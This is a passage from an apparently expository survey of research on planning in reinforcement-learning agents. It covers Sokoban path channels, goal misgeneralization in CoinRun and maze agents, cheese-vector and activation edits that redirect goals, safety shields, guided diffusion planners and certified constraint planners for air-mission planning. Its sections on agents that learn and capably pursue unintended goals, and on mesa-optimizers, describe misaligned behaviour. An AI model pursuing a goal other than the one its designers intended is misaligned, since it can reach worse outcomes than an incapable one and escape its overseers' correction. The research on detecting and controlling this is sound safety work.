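The probes in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* combined many activations and could pick up some that merely accompany the plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by Taufeeque and three of the same colleagues, examines the same network without probes. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers per square, and each number's values across the board form a channel, for 96 channels in all. The researchers looked at every channel as a picture of the board and found that many already show a route. For example, a "box right" channel lights up at the squares from which the player will push a box to the right.

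They sorted the channels by hand:

| Group | Channels | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future pushes in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The player's future steps in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future movements in several directions |
| Next action on the player's square | 4 | The player's next step |
| Next action on all squares | 4 | The same step, copied across the board |
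| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the player |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels. Some hold roughly the next ten steps, and others hold steps about 10 to 50 moves ahead. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, which would be a problem for a single map of arrows, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over, then passes it to a short-term channel.

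To check whether the network needs the path channels for planning, the researchers erased those channels' memory of the previous step, while still letting the network refill them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. There are more path channels than other channels, so the researchers also repeated the test on 37 path channels chosen at random, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

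They then edited the channels directly to make the player take a different action. The table shows how often this worked over 10,000 moves, with the earlier results for probes below:

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action on all squares | 99.7% |
| Next action on the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |
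| Box movement, through a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent movement, through a probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores are the weakest evidence of planning, because those channels hold only the next step and changing them is much like overriding the network's output. The box channels contain the plan, but their score is only slightly better than the probe's, and the margins of error overlap. The improvement is much clearer for the player's movements, though their score is still low. This is partly because the player's channels affect the next action only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't exclude the other cases.

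### How the network builds a route

Because the plan is visible in single channels, the researchers could work out how the network builds a route by looking at the kernels between those channels. Suppose a box is on square 3 of an empty row and a target is to its right, on square 8.

1. Some kernels respond to objects on the board. They activate the "box right" channel on square 3, where the box is, and on square 7, from which a push would put a box on the target.
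2. Extension kernels lengthen both pieces. The forward kernel activates square 4, because a box that leaves square 3 to the right arrives there. The backward kernel activates square 6. At the next step of computation the two pieces meet on square 5, and the route is complete.
3. Other kernels pass activation from one direction to another, so that a route can turn a corner. They are weaker than the straight ones, so routes tend to turn only when they can't continue ahead.
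4. Targets and walls add negative values, which stop the route from running past the target or into a wall.
5. Once the box routes exist, the agent movement channels copy them, shifted by one square to where the player has to stand, and add the walk to each box. The next-action channels pick out the player's next step.

The extension kernels contain part of a world model, since they encode where a box ends up after each push. The network learned this even though its training was model-free.

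They also remove bad routes. If square 5 is a wall, the negative value there spreads back along the route to squares 4 and 3 and weakens it, so another direction can take over. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* tests this on a 20-by-20 level in which a route growing back from the target runs into a wall. Normally the network abandons that branch and finds another. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network kept the branch and planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on cases where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value, taken from 512 levels. Making that value positive prevented the fading in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones.

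If a box has several possible routes, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square until only the strongest remains. The researchers set up a level with two equally good routes and removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels. Both routes then stayed active.

The shortest route usually wins this competition because it is completed first, and the activations don't record a route's length at all. To test whether the network compares lengths, the researchers started it with two incomplete routes already in its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When each route had two squares missing, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. Watching ordinary games could not reveal this, because a network that compared lengths would behave the same way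 in them.

To see whether other networks learn the same method, the researchers trained four more from different random starting weights. An automatic procedure found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original. All four had similar extension kernels, and most also had the pattern of mutual suppression. Training this kind of network on Sokoban therefore seems to produce the method regularly.

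### Larger levels

The network trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, and its final layers accept only that size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with a simple readout of the next action, which lets the rest of the network run on a board of any size. Without further training, the modified network solved 64 of 484 levels larger than the training boards in both dimensions. But it failed on a simple zigzag corridor once the board reached 16 by 16.

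*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* attributes this failure to the route fading as it gets longer. On a large board, the route dies out after 10 to 15 squares, and training had never required a longer one. For example, if each square passed on 90% of its activation to the next, 21% would be left after 15 squares and 1.5% after 40. The researchers multiplied the kernels that update the network's memory by 1.2. In this example, that would raise 90% to 108%, so the route would no longer fade. With this change, the network solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25 and a winding level of 40 by 40.

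The main text gives the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows that with 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop while the activations elsewhere change chaotically. The 1.2 figure is therefore more likely to be right. Either way, the range that works is narrow, and on much larger boards even the strengthened routes fade.

Unlike changing an arrow, this kind of steering repaired a general weakness. The researchers adjusted a few groups of weights, and they knew which ones to adjust because they had learned how routes grow. Multiplying all of the network's weights, or only the kernels of the path channels, gave worse results.

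### What remains unexplained

More than a fifth of the channels, 21 in all, have no label. The researchers consider them not very useful, and the small effect of erasing the non-path channels supports this. But the labels on the other channels are also incomplete. When the researchers predicted each channel's activations from the positions of the objects and the future moves, the correlation was 0.66 for box movement channels, 0.48 for combined path channels and 0.40 for unlabelled ones. The method therefore predicted the combined path channels only slightly better than the unlabelled ones. The researchers regard these correlations as lower limits, because they used only simple yes-or-no features.

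The player sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and comes back to the first, which saves steps, but the researchers don't know how the network decides when to switch. Shifting the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change which plan the network chooses, for no apparent reason. An operator who reads the arrows could therefore predict the network's route once it has settled on one, but not always before then.

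### Whether this counts as planning

Bush and colleagues' definition requires the network to form plans, evaluate them and act on them. The probes and path channels are strong evidence that it forms plans, and the edits show that it acts on them, but it is harder to establish that it evaluates them.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one, which they define as generating several plans, predicting how well each would turn out and choosing the best. In 2024 they concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. They couldn't find a value for each plan in the activations. The network also didn't need more thinking steps on the levels that take A*, a standard search algorithm, more work.

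The later finding that two competing routes can be active together, with one suppressing the other, makes the network's planning look more like search. However, the network seems to respond mainly to whether a route is possible, and less to how good it is. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), which uses the Sokoban findings as a checklist, includes revising a plan when the route is "infeasible or inferior". The evidence is better for infeasible routes than for inferior ones. Bush and colleagues published five examples in which a new wall blocked the planned route, and the network found another route in all of them. In five others, they removed a wall to open a shorter route, and the network switched to it in only three.

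If checking that a route is possible counts as predicting its consequences, the network plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* also calls it a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned to pursue a goal of its own through internal reasoning. The paper argues that the activations work like a value function, which differs from the training reward, though harmlessly here, because it ignores the penalty for each step. This argument is less convincing than the one for planning, because the preference for short routes comes from how fast they grow, and nobody has found any representation of a plan's total value in the network.

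The board-shaped memory probably makes this kind of plan unusually easy to learn and to find. Bush and colleagues found and edited similar arrows in a Sokoban network without a recurrent memory, but that network also processes the board as a grid. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studies model-free agents with a more general memory, which search for food in an open world. These agents return to places they have visited, explore where they are uncertain and keep track of locations independently of their own position. This suggests that planning-like behaviour doesn't depend on a board-shaped memory, but it is much weaker evidence of planning than a route that researchers can read and rewrite square by square.

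## Redirecting a network by editing its goal

The edits to the Sokoban network changed its route, but its goal was already correct. A planner can also learn the wrong goal and plan good routes to it. Suppose a convoy planner has trained only on maps where the supply depot is in the north. On those maps, driving to the depot and driving north earn the same reward, so the planner could have learned either goal. The two goals lead to different routes only when the depot is somewhere else, such as in the south.

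Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this failure goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. By contrast, the Pong agent that relied on its opponent's paddle simply played badly once the opponent was invisible. Langosco and colleagues consider a capable agent with the wrong goal more dangerous than an agent that gets stuck, because the capable agent can reach much worse outcomes.

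### How agents learn the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game about running and jumping past obstacles, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past enemies and obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

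To separate a wrong goal from mere incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward $R$, and the second is its probability under policies $d$ that nobody has optimised for anything. The weights $\eta$ measure how plausible each reward or policy is before we see the path. If the agent earns little of the intended reward but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the higher of the two on average, it has the wrong goal. For example, an agent that walks 20 steps through a new maze straight to an empty corner is probably heading for the corner. A policy that picked randomly among five actions would produce that exact path about once in 95 trillion attempts.

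More varied training makes an agent less likely to learn the wrong goal. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and the agent then found coins in any position. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested training methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These methods led to the wrong goal less often than training on randomly chosen levels, but didn't always find the intended policy. All of these remedies apply during training, so they don't help once a finished planner has the wrong goal.

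### Cheese or corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to guide a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. They varied the size of the top-right area where the cheese could appear. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals inside one of these trained networks. During its training, the cheese had always been in the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

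The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same kernels across the whole image, as in the Sokoban network. It has no memory. At each step it receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the whole maze and chooses to move in one of four directions or stay still. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares.

When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. Mini and colleagues ran the network on 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 in which it had to choose, leaving out those with cheese in the training area. Each of these mazes has a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so someone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time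 using only three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as each distance increased. The distance to the corner mattered most, and without it the model's accuracy fell to 75.9%. In one maze, the mouse detoured four squares for cheese near the top right, but in another it passed up cheese only two squares away near the start.

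The third distance is surprising, because being close in a straight line doesn't make cheese behind a wall easier to reach. Mini and colleagues think visual closeness itself draws the mouse to the cheese. The evidence is fairly weak. Leaving the third distance out lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%. When they fitted the model to 13 of the networks, including this one, the effect was zero in three and reversed in one.

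### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, one layer has 128 channels, with 32,768 activations in total. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze image. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found 11 channels in which a patch of positive activation moved with it. Channel 55, for example, is usually around 0.6 at the cheese and slightly negative elsewhere.

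These channels might also carry information about the walls or the mouse. To test this, the researchers transplanted activations between mazes:

1. They ran the network on maze A and noted its most likely action at the decision square.
2. They ran it on maze B, which had different walls, and recorded the 11 channels.
3. They ran it on maze A again, replaced the 11 channels with those from maze B, and let the network finish its computation.

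If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, the transplant should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In 200 mazes, the transplant changed the most likely action in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the position of the cheese.

As a control, Mini and colleagues transplanted 11 other channels, chosen at random. This time they measured the average change in the action probabilities over all open squares of 30 mazes:

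| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese was somewhere else. But they also had a larger effect than the other channels when the cheese was in the same place, which doesn't fit the idea that they carry only the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues suspect they happened to pick channels with an unusually strong influence on the network's actions.

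### Moving the target with one activation

If the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, a false peak in that channel should attract the mouse. The edit is simple:

1. The operator picks a target square in the maze.
2. A program finds the matching position in channel 55. The maze grid is 25 by 25 and the channel 16 by 16, so one activation covers about one and a half squares in each direction.
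3. At every step, the program sets that single activation to 5.5, roughly nine times the usual value at the cheese, and the network computes its next action as normal.

The mouse often walked to the chosen area and ignored the real cheese. In other cases it ignored the edit, just as the unedited network sometimes ignores cheese.

To measure control over the whole maze, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. They scored each attempt by the probabilities the network gave to the correct actions along the direct path:

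$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of steps and $a_i$ is the action that moves the mouse along the path from square $s_i$. A path of four steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.78. Taking the root makes long and short paths comparable, but the score is then not a success rate. If a path of 20 steps scores 0.7, the chance that the mouse follows it without deviating is less than 0.1%, although a mouse that pauses or turns back may still reach the end.

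In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647. Setting one activation in each of the 11 channels to 1.0 gave 0.695. The improvement is small, but a stronger edit to channel 55 alone could not match it. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of locating cheese that the researchers didn't find. This redundancy is a problem for an operator because the unedited parts can still respond to the real cheese.

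Control also depended heavily on where the target was. The mouse starts in the bottom left, and its usual route leads to the top right. When the researchers edited the seven most effective channels, targets on this route scored about 0.9. The score fell below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away from the route, and to about 0.2 for those further away, which is what a policy choosing randomly among the five actions would score. The edit still raised the score at every distance, because the unedited network was even less likely to go to remote squares. The high scores on the usual route partly reflect the mouse's tendency to go that way without any edit. An operator could therefore move the mouse's destination along its usual route quite reliably, but could send it to the bottom right much less reliably.

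### Subtracting the cheese

The second edit makes the mouse ignore the cheese. Mini and colleagues ran the network twice on the same maze, once with the cheese and once without, with the mouse at its starting square. The difference between the two sets of activations is the cheese vector:

$$v = \text{Activ}(\text{maze with cheese}) - \text{Activ}(\text{maze without cheese})$$

The vector contains one number for each of the 32,768 activations. If an activation is 0.6 with the cheese and −0.2 without it, its entry is 0.8. At every later step, the researchers subtracted the vector from the network's current activations. The result exactly matches the activations for the maze without cheese when the mouse is at the starting square, but only approximately elsewhere, because the activations also change as the mouse moves.

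In 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Most of the lost probability went to the path towards the top right, so the mouse could still navigate. Adding random numbers of a similar size instead made its movements incoherent.

Mini and colleagues conclude that subtracting the vector mostly keeps information about the cheese from reaching the later layers, rather than removing the desire for cheese. In several mazes, the edited network behaved just like the unedited network with no cheese in the maze, though in a few it didn't. If the subtraction removed the desire, adding the vector should make the mouse seek cheese more often, but it had almost no effect. The vector also worked in a different maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its position in the original maze.

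The same probably applies to the false peak in channel 55, which the later layers seem to process as cheese at the chosen square. Both edits change where the network detects its target, or whether it detects one, but they don't give it a new kind of target. For the convoy planner, this would be like moving the depot on its internal map, which is useful for redirecting a convoy but doesn't train the planner to route to a hospital.

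Mini and colleagues also made a vector for the corner. They opened a path to the extreme top right of a maze and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector drew the mouse further into the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. Using the two vectors together could make the mouse ignore the cheese and go all the way to the corner.

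Researchers had already used similar vectors in 2022 to change the style of a language model's sentences. Alexander Turner, who supervised the maze experiments, later worked with others to apply the method to the behaviour of much larger language models.

### An agent with several targets

The maze contains only one object to find. Researchers later studied a smaller network with five convolutional layers that plays a game called Heist. The agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem.

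They expected separate channels for each target, like the cheese channels. Instead, when they put different targets at the end of the same corridor, the same channels responded to all of them at different levels. Large negative activations marked the parts of the maze where the agent still had something to collect. Each time the agent picked up an object, the activations around that spot rose to nearly zero. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 at the end.

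This suggested a crude edit, which was to add the same number to every activation in a layer. The researchers tested it in a cross-shaped maze without locks, where the agent could go straight to any of the four targets:

| Layer edited | Number added | Target | How often the agent went to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Blue key | 93% |
| Last convolutional | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| Last convolutional | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
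| Second convolutional | +0.3 | Red key | 75% |

A plausible explanation for the first row of edits is that raising all the activations makes the game look further along, as if the agent already had the blue key and needed the green key next. But this doesn't explain why lowering them in the same layer sends the agent to the red key, or why a small increase in an earlier layer does the same. The gem was the hardest target to select. Edits to the first layer sent the agent there in up to 50% of attempts, while edits to the last convolutional layer did so in only 3%. An operator would have to find the right number for each target by trial and error.

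A more precise edit set the activations to zero in three of the four arms, which made those arms look finished. The agent then went to the remaining arm every time. When the researchers shuffled the targets, it still avoided those three arms, whatever was in them. This edit can therefore keep the agent out of an area, or send it to one by ruling out the others, but it can't make the agent look for the red key wherever the key is.

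Zero is within the normal range of these activations, so the network was probably responding much as it does after collecting an object. Most attempts to attract the agent by changing a single channel needed values far outside that range, so they are weaker evidence of how the network normally works. The results also come mainly from one training stage of one small network, and vectors like the cheese vector worked much less well in that network.

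### Old goals and missing goals

The maze network pursues the cheese in some situations and the top right in others, and in some mazes the mouse settles in a place that is neither. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how such mixtures arise. They trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross, in a maze. Most agents trained in two stages, with a different target in each. Brown and Young then offered the agents pairs of objects, some with new colours or shapes, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

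Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and used these scores to predict the agents' choices, with the same formula that Gong and Zhang use for people's choices between clips. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Many agents still favoured the shape or colour of their first target after training on the second. If the two targets shared a feature, such as colour, the agents also learned to value the new shape much less. Retraining an agent on the right goal may therefore leave the wrong one partly in place.

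It's also hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

Some agents may have no goal in their activations to edit. *Searching for Goals* examined an agent with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a game about gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. Linear probes could predict its likely goals from its activations, but probes trained on the original observation did just as well, because the agent's surroundings and supplies usually make the next task obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

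Changing the weights worked better. The researchers retrained copies of the agent with new rewards, such as one given only for killing cows, then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original agent to do as well as the retrained copy. However, each new goal needed its own retraining. *Searching for Goals* suggests that the transferred weights strengthen existing habits, such as attacking a nearby cow, and finds no sign of a general planner that an operator could point at any goal.

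## Limiting and guiding plans without explaining the network

Some networks may have no goal that an operator can find and edit, and even in the maze network the edits worked reliably only near the mouse's usual route. Neither problem matters much if people can control a planner through the plans it produces. An officer who doesn't know how the convoy planner works internally could still forbid it to use bridges after dark, tell it that time matters more than fuel, and pick one of the routes it proposes.

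This kind of control doesn't require a faithful explanation of the network. If a program checks every route against the rule about bridges, no approved route breaks the rule, whether the network looks ahead or relies on a shortcut. The check still works after developers retrain or replace the network, whereas they would have to find the cheese channels again in each new network. Checking a plan is also often easier than making one. For example, anyone can replay the 23 moves of a Sokoban solution and see that it works.

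### Blocking unsafe actions

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to add a shield, the component that blocks unsafe actions. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. A post-shield is easier to add, but it can slow learning if the agent is still in training.

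To work out which actions are safe, a program needs a written safety rule and a model of the environment. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. For an absolute guarantee, the program assumes the worst about everything the agent can't control. It marks the states that break the rule, then works backwards, marking every state from which the agent can't be sure of avoiding a marked state. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

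In the Sokoban level with boxes A and B, the rule might be that the level must stay solvable. The program would mark every position with both boxes against the bottom wall as unsolvable, since there is only one target there, and the shield would block the first push down. The network would then have to make another move, whatever led it to choose the push. But the shield can't make the network finish the level, because walking in circles forever doesn't break the rule.

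Assuming the worst can rule out every useful action. A delivery drone, for example, can never be certain that a gust won't push it into a building. Probabilistic shields therefore calculate the risk that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to a violation within $h$ steps:

$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} \text{risk}(s',a',h-1)$$

The risk is 1 once a violation has happened. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most $\varepsilon$, a limit the operator sets.

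The minimum in this formula assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, which it may not do. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps and a limit of 10%. At each step the agent can take a harmless action or one that fails 10% of the time. The shield always allows the risky action, because the agent could still be careful afterwards. An agent that takes it all four times fails with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%. A shield that tracks earlier risks avoids this, but it is harder to compute and tends to be too restrictive.

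A limit above zero can still be the better choice. In a simulation of a drone flying in wind, the agent without a shield learned to fly close to the buildings, and the agent with a limit of zero took a long way round. Agents with limits of 3% and 5% flew between the buildings, but slightly farther from them than the agent without a shield. They also learned faster and earned more reward than the other two.

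### Explaining what a shield blocks

Shields are usually large lookup tables, so people who work with one may understand it no better than they understand the network. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a shield's verdicts with small decision trees instead. They first sort states into four categories:

- **Safe:** every action has an acceptable risk.
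- **Critical:** some actions are too risky.
- **Dangerous:** all actions are too risky, but nothing has gone wrong yet. The shield allows only the least risky one.
- **Unsafe:** a violation has already happened.

Suppose a car is 4 metres behind an obstacle, and its operator asks why it is not allowed to keep its speed. The first tree classifies the situation as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second tree shows that only braking is allowed because the distance is below 5 metres. If the operator wants to know more, a third tree shows that after one more step at this speed, the car would be 2 metres from the obstacle and would then hit it even if it braked.

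For a simulated three-lane highway on which the car can change its speed, the lookup table has 232,216 entries, and a single tree that replaces it has 555 nodes. In Rieder and colleagues' method, the first tree has 57 nodes and the second has about 45 on average. Computing the shield took 50 seconds on a laptop. The trees are this small partly because people supplied useful quantities, such as the distance to the nearest car. Rieder and colleagues measured how understandable the trees are by their size and haven't yet tested them with users.

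The trees are faithful to the shield because they reproduce its decisions exactly, but they don't explain how the network chooses among the actions the shield allows. An officer could learn why the main road is forbidden, but not why the planner chooses the detour over the ford.

### Guiding a plan while it forms

A shield only removes options, and an operator may also want to pull the whole plan towards something. Planners that use diffusion, a technique best known from image generators, make this possible. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, introduced one called Diffuser. It starts with random numbers in place of a plan and refines them over many steps into a sequence of states and actions. At each step the network proposes a slightly cleaner plan $\mu$, and the program draws the next version at random from close to it. Guidance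 shifts the centre of this draw:

$$\tau^{k-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + \alpha\,\Sigma\,\nabla J(\mu),\ \Sigma\big)$$

Here $\tau^{k-1}$ is the next version of the plan, and $\Sigma$ is the amount of randomness at this step. $J$ is a score that the operator chooses, $\nabla J(\mu)$ is the change to the plan that raises this score fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the guidance. To keep a quantity low, the operator uses its negative as the score.

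Suppose the midpoint of a drone's path is 2 metres above the ground, and the operator wants it at 5. A suitable score is $J = -\tfrac{1}{2}(x-5)^2$, where $x$ is the height of the midpoint. At 2 metres its gradient is 3, so with $\Sigma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$ the centre rises to 2.3 metres. At the next step the network can adjust the rest of the path to fit, and the guidance is applied again. The network's weights never change. The operator can also specify the end point and let the network fill in a path to it.

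*VG-Steer* (2026) lists human input, learned models and spatial costs as possible sources of the score, and derives its own score from the distances between objects in a recorded demonstration. *DynaGuide* (2025) uses a separate model to predict the results of actions, and an operator can swap that model without changing the planner. Generating several plans and picking the best is simpler, but guidance can also produce plans that the planner would rarely propose on its own.

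However, guidance only makes a plan more likely to satisfy the operator. If the score and the network favor different plans, the result may be a compromise that satisfies neither. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) also notes that such methods are often tested on fairly simple objectives, such as staying close to a known good path.

A person can also guide a plan with a drawing. *SketchPlan* (Norelius, Feldman and Schwager, 2025) lets a user draw a line on the image from a drone's depth camera, and the planner turns it into a three-dimensional path in 0.4 seconds. People draw a straight flight forwards as a vertical line, although from the drone it would look almost like a single dot. The researchers therefore collected 872 hand-drawn sketches of known paths, which took about two hours, and trained a small model to translate sketches into paths as they would appear from the drone. The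 diffusion model that produces the three-dimensional path learned from about 32,000 automatically generated paths.

In this design, the planner learned to follow the sketch as an input, so it needs no score at run time. In real flights, the drone succeeded every time in places with low or medium clutter, but only 40% of the time in highly cluttered places it hadn't seen before. The planner usually avoids obstacles but can't guarantee it, so Norelius and colleagues added a filter that moves any colliding point of the path to a nearby free position.

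### What a limit of 5% means

Operators can agree on a limit and still mean different things by it. Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, show this with an example of two equally likely contexts, A and B, and three options:

| Option | Reward | Violations in A | Violations in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky plan | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
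| Cautious plan | 0.8 | 0% | 10% |
| Defer | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |

If the limit applies to the average over both contexts, the planner can use the cautious plan everywhere, because the average of 0% and 10% is 5%. The mean reward is 0.8, but the violation rate in context B is twice the limit. If the limit applies to each context separately, the planner can toss a coin in B to choose between the cautious plan and deferring, which gives a violation rate of 5% there and a mean reward of 0.675. If every plan the planner might choose has to meet the limit, it must always defer in B, and the mean reward falls to 0.55.

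The planner also has to learn these rates from trials. If a plan's true violation rate is 5%, the chance of $n$ trials without a violation is $0.95^n$. This is 5.1% for 58 trials and 4.8% for 59, so it takes 59 trials without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5%. With one violation, it takes 93 trials. A planner that avoids anything risky may never collect enough trials. It would then defer in both contexts, with no violations and a reward of 0.3.

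Bagci and colleagues tested these ideas with CONCORD, a system that proposes a complete plan for a simulated air mission or recommends standing down. It chooses among 8,640 possible plans. A mission counts as a violation if too few crewed aircraft survive, if one returns with too little fuel, or if one enters closed airspace. The researchers trained each of seven methods three times, on 8,000 missions each time, and tested each resulting planner on 200 new missions in each of five scenarios.

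Their own method, HardNet-PPO, builds on a common reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO. It restricts the planner to a certified set of plans:

1. Five classifiers learn from past missions to predict the chance that a plan violates a limit.
2. A plan enters the set only if even the most pessimistic classifier puts its risk at 5% or less. Standing down is always in the set.
3. The planner can't choose any plan outside the set, except during training. There it may explore as long as violations stay near 5% in each scenario, so one violation stops exploration in that scenario for about 20 missions.
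4. In the last quarter of training, exploration stops, and the program uses the results to set the final risk threshold for each scenario. In one case it lowered the threshold from 5% to 1.3%.

"Certified" therefore means that a plan passed a learned and calibrated test, and the classifiers can still be wrong. The results were as follows, where "alternatives" are plans drawn at random from the planner's own probabilities:

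| Method | Reward | Violations, top plan | Violations, alternatives | Worst scenario, alternatives | Missions not carried out, top plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limits | 0.686 | 44.2% | 42.9% | 99.5% | 0% |
| PPO-Lag | 0.581 | 0.4% | 5.8% | 31.5% | 26.7% |
| PPO-Lag+M | 0.570 | 6.8% | 7.9% | 74.0% | 20.0% |
| CPO | 0.497 | 1.7% | 5.1% | 19.5% | 54.6% |
| FOCOPS | 0.500 | 0.4% | 2.9% | 21.5% | 46.7% |
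| ASCPO | 0.349 | 0.8% | 18.0% | 39.0% | 95.3% |
| HardNet-PPO | 0.574 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |

The four methods from PPO-Lag to FOCOPS limit the average violation rate. PPO-Lag+M also excludes routes that are known to cross closed airspace, as HardNet-PPO does. ASCPO limits a cautious estimate of the cost instead of the average, but it hardly learned anything in this task.

Some planners violated limits much more often in one scenario than they did on average. One CPO planner violated a limit in 3.4% of its tests overall but in 17% of those in one scenario. For the top plan, PPO-Lag and FOCOPS did as well as HardNet-PPO, so an officer who sees only one recommendation would gain little safety from the certified set, but the advantage is clear for an officer who wants several plans. HardNet-PPO's measured violation rate stayed below 5% in every scenario and training run, for both the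 top plan and the alternatives. In 27 of those 30 tests, the 200 missions were also enough to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 5%.

The certified method often stood down when it didn't have to. In one scenario, one plan earns about 0.7 and caused no violations in 200 tests, but HardNet-PPO never found it in two of three training runs. In one of those runs, 55 of its 58 exploratory missions violated a limit, and in the other, 54 of 64 did, so it never collected the 59 clean trials it needed. PPO without limits found such a plan in two runs, but only after a phase in which about two thirds of its missions violated a limit. Bagci and colleagues conclude that a planning tool should distinguish between "no acceptable plan exists" and "no plan has been certified yet", because more simulation can help only with the second.

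A certified plan can also be useless. In another scenario, HardNet-PPO recommended a plan that broke no limit in 200 missions but never achieved its objective. The planners' recommendations also varied little with the details of a situation. In 72 of 105 tests, a planner gave the same recommendation for all 200 variations of a scenario.

### Revising a plan in conversation

CONCORD's users can set limits, but they can't tell it what they dislike about a plan. COA-GPT, from the US Army Research Laboratory, is built around such feedback. It uses a language model instead of a planner trained by reinforcement learning. In the version Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe in *COA-GPT*, the commander enters the objective, the terrain and the available forces. Within seconds, the system returns a plan with a name, a short description and a map. The commander can then ask for changes in plain language.

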